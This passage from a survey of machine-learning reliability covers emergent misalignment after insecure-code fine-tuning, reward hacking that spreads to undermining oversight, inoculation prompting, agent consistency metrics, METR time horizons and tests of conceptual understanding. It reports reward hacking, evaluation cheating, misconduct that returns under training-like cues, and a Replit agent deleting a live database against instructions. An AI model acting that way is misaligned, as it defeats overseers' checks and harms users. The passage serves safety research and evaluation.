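Models trained on a comparison dataset of secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned. A second comparison dataset kept the insecure answers, but the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on it did not become misaligned on the original tests either. The insecure code alone therefore could not account for the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the change depended on the intention the answers implied, since secretly giving someone dangerous code suggests a malicious assistant in a way that providing it for a lesson does not.

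This can be understood as another case of underspecification. The insecure answers fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "behave like a malicious assistant". The model can already imitate such a character because it was pretrained on human text, so a small change in the weights may be enough to make it do so. Researchers often describe this as a change in the model's persona, the character it presents in conversation. The idea fits the results, but the comparisons do not show what changed inside the network.

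MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct in a similar way. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training where these hacks were possible. As the model learned to hack, a range of tests also found more misconduct that the training had never rewarded, including working against human oversight.

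The experiment was more realistic than fine-tuning on deliberately bad answers, because the model produced the hacks itself and the tasks came from real training. However, the researchers had told the model about the hacks and chosen tasks where the hacks worked, so the result does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary training run. MacDiarmid and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the one for insecure code. People associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct in their writing, so training that strengthens cheating may strengthen the others too.

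### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

If the implied intention matters, developers might prevent the spread by changing what the bad behaviour implies. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that permits or requests the behaviour, such as a statement that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this task. The model still learns to hack, but its hacks now fit the rule "follow the instruction" and no longer imply that it is acting against the user's wishes. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

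In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, a single line of this kind reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked almost every time during training. Tan and colleagues used a blunter instruction, training a model on the insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the model misbehaved less when the prompt was absent.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the model's normal conditions of use. On this account, the behaviour remains in the network and the training prompt can still bring it out. Whether that is safe depends on how closely a prompt has to resemble the training prompt before the behaviour returns.

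### Fixes that depend on the context

Dubiński and colleagues tested this for inoculation and for two more common remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones and training on good examples afterwards. They asked each model the usual open questions, then asked them again with a cue that resembled the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a text string in Python. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

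| Training | Model | No cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | almost 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | almost 0% | 7.1% |

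Mixing good conversations into the training data therefore made the models look safe on the usual questions but left much of the misconduct in place. Even when good conversations made up only a tenth of the data, the models showed very little misconduct on those questions. Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better, leaving only about one misaligned answer in 250 even with the cue.

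The last row shows that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers when a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, although models trained on this code had seemed unaffected in the earlier comparison. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. A legitimate request in the training data seems to limit the spread of misalignment but doesn't always prevent it.

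A dataset of recipes shows why mixing in harmless data can fail. Each fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other recipes were harmless. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry". The figure was 8.7% for a user who felt bored on a fishing trip and 0% for one who felt bored on a road trip.

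The harmless recipes ruled out "always cause harm" as a description of the training data. But they contained no fish, so "cause harm when fish or the sea comes up" still fitted every example. Likewise, the good conversations in the other experiment gave no evidence about how to behave when a request looked like a coding task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random worked because the coin was no longer always at the end of the level. By the same reasoning, good examples should help most when they share the context of the bad ones, as safe fish recipes would. Dubiński and colleagues' main comparisons do not test this directly.

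Inoculation left similar traces. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, it gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not give such answers under these prompts. The inoculated model may have partly learned to misbehave after any short statement about what kind of assistant it was.

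In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in an unusual format. When asked for its name in this format, a model trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, four of them never gave that name and three gave it in at most 1% of answers. When tested with it, the nine models for which inoculation had worked gave the name almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses mostly the same words. Inoculation had a weaker effect on general misconduct, which appeared in 11% of answers without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the instruction was present again. A different inoculation instruction left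 far fewer triggers, so the exact wording matters.

These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tried conditions closer to those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to the open questions were misaligned if the training instruction was present. This fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. However, learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, one of the other models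 they tried. It is uncertain how much of this applies to reinforcement learning at a large company, though MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misconduct that depended on context after training their model further on human preferences.

The lesson for developers is to test with prompts that resemble the training data as well as with ordinary questions. A model trained on insecure code alone scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This was clearly worse than the original GPT-4o. The models trained on the recipe mixture, or on good conversations after the insecure code, did about as well as the original, so this test would not have revealed the problem.

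Harris and colleagues propose a related method that describes the quality of the feedback instead of permitting bad behaviour. In a small experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right, and earned some reward for agreeing even when the answer was wrong. Each training prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a description that never appeared in training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the label well, but in the other three it went on agreeing with the user, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

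## Reliability across repeated runs and long tasks

A model's results can also vary randomly after training, from one attempt to the next. This variation is most serious for agents, here meaning language models that run in a loop with tools to search the web, edit files or issue refunds over many steps. Developers usually judge an agent by its average success rate, which hides the variation.

### What an average success rate hides

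Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent. If it tries a task five times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%,

but the chance of five successes is

0.8⁵ = 33%.

Researchers call these two figures pass@5 and pass^5. A high pass@5 is enough for a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, but an airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund for five customers needs a high pass^5.

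Another agent could also average 80% by always solving the same four-fifths of its tasks and never solving the rest. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%. Retrying failed tasks would not help, but its operator could find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

Errors also add up within a single attempt. If each step of a task has a 99% chance of success, the chance that a hundred steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

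This calculation assumes that every error is fatal and that errors occur independently. Agents often notice and repair their mistakes, and an agent that repaired nine in ten errors would finish about 90% of its hundred-step tasks. Errors can also cluster, for example when a wrong assumption early in a task spoils the steps that follow. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, an error rate of 1% produces about 100 errors. If ten of the runs contain ten errors each, the other 90 have none.

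Clustered failures can also make a system less reliable than multiplying probabilities suggests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose an agent and its checker each miss 10% of faults. Together they would miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same faults.

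### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, agents meet an open-ended range of requests, and the software around them keeps changing. The Princeton group therefore took the requirements that aviation, nuclear power and similar industries set for their systems and grouped them into four dimensions.

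| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs give the same result? | average of (2*p* − 1)² |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | accuracy under changed conditions ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence show when the agent will fail? | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

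In the consistency formula, *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. With only five runs, chance tends to make the score somewhat too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

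Consistency also covers how an agent works. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. A third measure covers the use of resources such as time and money. It divides the standard deviation of the amount used by the mean and converts the result into a score. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

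For predictability, *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This formula, known as the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely average confidence matches average accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. This is the same measure, AUC, used earlier for how well the pneumonia network ranked X-rays.

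Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always states 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. It scores 0.79. The second states 95% confidence on every success and 30% on every failure. Its calibration is worse, at 0.875, but its confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, and it scores 0.97.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score would be 0.975 with either low-severity violations (weight 0.25) in 10% of tasks or violations of the highest severity (weight 1) in 2.5% of tasks, though most companies would find the latter much worse.

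### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that are simple for people but require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and can change a database of bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

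The researchers ran each agent on every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, since temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Results still varied, because rounding errors in the hardware depend on details such as how many requests a server is handling.

The researchers also gave each agent five paraphrases of every task, with abbreviations and typing errors like those of real users. In separate runs, they caused faults such as timeouts or server errors in 20% of the agent's tool calls, or changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and judged rule violations.

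Overall reliability improved only slightly over these 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The four dimensions improved at different rates.

- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. They chose similar types of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.
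- **Robustness** to faults and changed formats was high for most models. Paraphrases caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can start a completely different search.
- **Predictability** improved in part. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
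- **Safety** improved, with the newest models breaking the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

Better calibration has limited use without better discrimination. An agent may correctly estimate that it gets three in four tasks right but be unable to indicate which ones to check. Calibration also remained poor. Every agent was badly overconfident on τ-bench, although the newer Claude models were less so. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

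Marking errors can make an agent look less predictable than it is. If an agent confidently solves a task but the answer key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Calibration scores were clearly better on the 26 verified tasks than on the full set. Consistency did not reliably improve on the verified tasks, so faulty tasks cannot explain why it was low.

### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

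These results come from two benchmarks, each run with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and a different scaffold could change them. The τ-bench results cover 26 tasks, so a single task is worth almost four percentage points. The safety scores depend on another language model's judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is partly subjective. For example, an agent that issues refunds should be consistent, but consistency is a fault in one that suggests story ideas.

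Rabanser and colleagues answer a more basic objection, that capable models will become reliable anyway because a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. They reply that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks. At any lower accuracy, one agent may fail on the same tasks every time, so its operator can learn to avoid them, while another may fail unpredictably. An agent that scores well on a benchmark's original wording may also fail when the tasks are paraphrased.

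Their reply is right about present agents, but their consistency formula depends on accuracy more than they suggest. If average accuracy is *m*, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*m* − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so very accurate agents must score as consistent. Weak agents can also score well by always failing, which probably explains why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. The objection therefore becomes stronger as accuracy approaches 100%, although even 99% is too low for a long chain of steps if errors are not repaired.

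### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures long tasks differently. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it has a given chance of success, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon and put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

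chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. Taken at face value, these two points give a *b* of about 0.83. On the same curve, the horizon would be about half an hour at 95% success and four minutes at 99%. Those last two figures are extrapolations, and METR's tasks are not designed to measure such rare failures. The figures still show how quickly the usable task length can shrink when an employer needs a success rate above 50%.

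The gap between 16 hours and 3 hours is also evidence against a constant risk of failure per hour. At a constant risk, a model with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task would have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 5 hours. The measured figure of 3 hours suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. The comparison is rough because 16 hours is a lower limit.

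An 80% horizon is still an average over tasks. A model can reach it by solving 80% of the tasks on every attempt and always failing the rest, or by having an 80% chance of solving each task. The horizon therefore measures how success changes with task length, but not how consistent the model is across repeated attempts at the same task.

The longest horizons are also very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has few very long tasks, and the human times for many of them are guesses rather than measurements. In a June 2026 summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested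 with the same scaffold. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described AI R&D-relevant capabilities as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Agents succeed less often in everyday work than the benchmark horizons suggest. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's data on its own researchers' use of agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring model training but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

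Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and office work is often less clear-cut. This plausibly explains a gap, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and if those tasks were harder, the figures would understate the progress.

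### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Low consistency leaves open what an agent's failures have in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by doing the same wrong thing each time or by doing different things. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time is right on average and has no bias, but its squared error is also 9, and all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as

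incoherence = variance / error,

with both quantities added up over all the questions. It is 0 for the model that always answers 13 and 1 for the model that alternates. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level would score close to 0, because it failed in much the same way every time.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. For the software repairs, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. For multiple choice, they used a version of the split based on KL divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

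In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly lowering incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

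The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small Transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell sharply as the Transformers got larger, while variance fell more slowly.

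Hägele and colleagues concluded in a blog post on the paper that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still expected a badly chosen training goal to cause consistent failures, so they thought reward hacking deserved relatively more attention.

### What the word "incoherence" claims

Critics objected that "incoherence" is too broad a name for what the formula measures. A model with a tiny error can have high incoherence if most of that error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. A good poker player who varies his play on purpose might also look incoherent. Hägele and colleagues have since changed the term to "error-incoherence".

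If a model passes a unit test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it equals *p* and rises as the model passes more often. The table compares incoherence with Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency.

| Chance of passing | Outcome consistency | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
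| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A model whose success rate rises from 50% to 99% becomes far more consistent, yet its incoherence nearly doubles. High incoherence therefore means that when a model fails, another attempt would probably succeed or at least go differently, not that the model behaves erratically overall.

Another objection is that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while longer arguments can justify any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, even if longer reasoning did not make the model less consistent. Dividing attempts at the median length does not rule this out, because it still compares short and long arguments about the same question.

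The measure also combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, act without looking up a fact it could have found with one search, or weigh two conflicting instructions differently each time. All three can appear as variance, but they need different fixes. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should solve only the first, and giving the agent an easy way to ask for information should help mainly with the second.

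The claim about size is the weakest. Critics pointed out that incoherence on MMLU fell with size in Google's Gemma 3 models for four of five groups of questions, and rose only slightly for the hardest group. The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, where Hägele and colleagues believed the training reward matched what they wanted. The results are therefore little evidence about a far more capable model with a hidden goal, which might behave well on every such test.

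Despite these objections, the correlation between length and variance holds. It appeared across several models and kinds of task, and it does not follow from the definition of incoherence, since making a single unit test harder lowers its incoherence. Its cause is unknown. The correlation suggests that repeated attempts can reduce a larger share of the error on long tasks than on short ones.

### Voting, checking and abstaining

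A common way to use repeated attempts is to take a majority vote. If an agent is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its attempts are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting reduces variance but not bias, so a mistake the agent usually makes becomes even more likely. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change.

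Shared errors limit the gain, as they do with ensembles of reward models. Rabanser and colleagues note that language models often share training data and make the same mistakes, so even agents from different companies may help less than the same number of agents with independent errors would.

Checking works better than voting when a right answer is rare but easy to recognise. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and tries again whenever a checker rejects its work. If the checker accepts all correct work and 10% of incorrect work, about 98% of the accepted results are correct. A checker gives less protection if the agent can exploit it, as with the faulty coding tests.

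An agent can also decline a task or pass it to a person. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour when the agent detects that its reasoning is incomplete, although most benchmarks reward a guess instead. How much it helps depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates the tasks it would get right from those it would get wrong. If an agent would get 80 of 100 tasks right and hands over the 20 it is least confident about, it would make no errors on the other 80 with perfect discrimination, but would get about 16 of them wrong if its confidence were uninformative. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, most models could raise their accuracy on GAIA somewhat by abstaining. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did noticeably better than if they had abstained at random.

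Voting and retrying are safe only when a failed attempt does no lasting harm. A developer can generate five drafts of a program and discard four, but an agent can't safely do the same with emails or refunds, because each one takes effect when it is sent. Even a single retry can cause a double payment if the first payment appeared to time out but went through. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A backup might have restored the data, but voting or retrying afterward could not have.

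Such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. Developers can have several copies of a model vote on a plan, or let the agent practise on a copy of the database. Pan and colleagues recommend giving agents few permissions and making risky actions pass independent checks, so that the agent cannot waive the rules itself. A person can also approve each action, which is partly why programmers can use coding assistants that are often wrong. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful if a person approves its actions, but if it works unattended, every failure in the other 10% takes effect.

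## What tests of understanding have found

A high score on an exam or a set of puzzles is weak evidence by itself that a language model understands the subject, because its training data may have included the answers and the grader may be wrong. Researchers have therefore designed experiments to distinguish ability from other causes of a high score. They first ran most of these experiments on models from 2025 or earlier, and only some of the experiments have newer versions.

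### Leaked answers and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software, had both problems. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

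The faulty tests affect at least 82 repairs, or about 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail more often. Leaks and faulty tests can also combine. Suppose a test requires a function name that appears in the original repair but not in the instructions. A good programmer who has not seen the original will probably fail, while a model that memorised it will pass. Further gains by models that already score highly may therefore come from memory.

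Researchers can write new questions to avoid testing a model on ones it saw in training, but the results still need interpreting. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. In one classic test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-4 matched people on established tests of false belief, but those tests were probably in its training data. It scored about 10 percentage points below people on a set of new questions.

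Ullman then made the bag in the story transparent. GPT-3.5, an older model, often missed that the person could now see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues replied that many such errors came from poor knowledge of the physical world, since they disappeared when the text explained what a person can see through a transparent bag. The same wrong answer can therefore come from failing to track beliefs or failing to work out what someone can see.

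### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Examiners ask a few questions and infer from the answers how someone would do on many others. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

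Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that separates *f*\* from every wrong interpretation a person might hold, so a person who answers all of them correctly must have the right interpretation. A model, however, might hold interpretations that no person would, such as "a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, unless it mentions winter". It could then answer the keystone questions correctly and still be wrong about winter poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages said to have been only facades.

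The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
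|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the first rate so that 1 means guessing, which makes it look worse than it is. The errors are still frequent. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

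The researchers also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then had the same model classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, compared with fewer than 2% for o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as consistent as o3-mini but got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so inconsistency about a concept cannot explain all the errors.

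In an automated version, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that rejects its own answer must have got either the answer or the grade wrong. But the figure also includes any careless slips in answering or grading, as well as misunderstandings of the concept.

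A more serious objection is that the study did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. Students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. The researchers respond with examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, but it predicted later success only modestly better. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

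### Unintended rules behind correct answers

A model can also reach a correct answer using a rule its testers did not intend. Researchers have studied this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) found that people did far better than the programs it tested, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap.

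Two years later, the best model had closed that gap when given the grids as numbers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for both the answer and the rule behind it on 480 ConceptARC tests. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

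| Solver | Correct answers | Of these, answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to list the least common colour codes in numerical order and take the second, or the only one if there was just one. Claude's rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the correct answer, although the code numbers were arbitrary labels. The rule is a shortcut in the sense used for image networks, except that the model worked it out from a few examples instead of learning it in training.

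The gap between models and people is less certain than the table suggests. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models in the table received grids of numbers, which make numerical rules more likely. Beger and colleagues accept that people given numbers might use similar shortcuts, but reply that others had used scores on the same number grids to claim that models reason with humanlike concepts.

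The rule a model states may also differ from the process that produced its answer. In the cases the team examined, the answer matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time, so the rules were not arbitrary. But when the team ran each model three times on 48 of the tests, its stated rule received the same classification in all three runs in only about 55% of the cases that could be compared.

When the tests were shown as pictures instead of numbers, o3 answered 29.2% correctly but stated the intended rule on 40.0%. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. In this format, accuracy understated how often the models had identified the intended rule, partly because they had trouble reading the size of the grid.

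### Newer models on similar puzzles

Nobody appears to have repeated the original potemkin test, or the analysis of stated rules, on models from 2026. The closest substitute for both is the benchmark in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which applies the potemkin design to ARC. For each of 400 public puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, create an example, repair a faulty one, and find a possible input for a given output.

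On the ordinary version of the puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84% and 89%. The five models tested passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of puzzles, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4%, but passed all five tests on 38.6% of puzzles, while MiniMax M2.5 fell from 72.9% to 20.6%.

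Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities, as with repeated attempts. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each of five checks has only a 44% chance of passing them all. Results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test, to see what using different tests added. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while five repeats of a single test did so in 20.2%. Without the task of creating an example, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating one test would also have found.

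The study also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another test, the program's output matched that answer only 21.1% of the time. This figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a correct program nearly always agrees with the answer key and so will usually conflict with a wrong answer. The mismatch does rule out the possibility that the model was consistently following a different rule that also fitted the demonstrations. But each test took place in a new conversation, where the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again.

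On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. These puzzles could not have leaked, whereas the makers of some leading models are known to have trained on the public puzzles. But the new puzzles were probably harder, most models ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how often people would pass all five tests.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models tested, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it clearly had a working rule for some of them. It solved some grids but not others in about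 70% of puzzles, perhaps because its rule was only partly correct or because it made mistakes in applying a correct one.

The same models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Leaked answers may explain part of this difference, but some of the new puzzles, particularly those on counting, also present their concept in a less familiar way.

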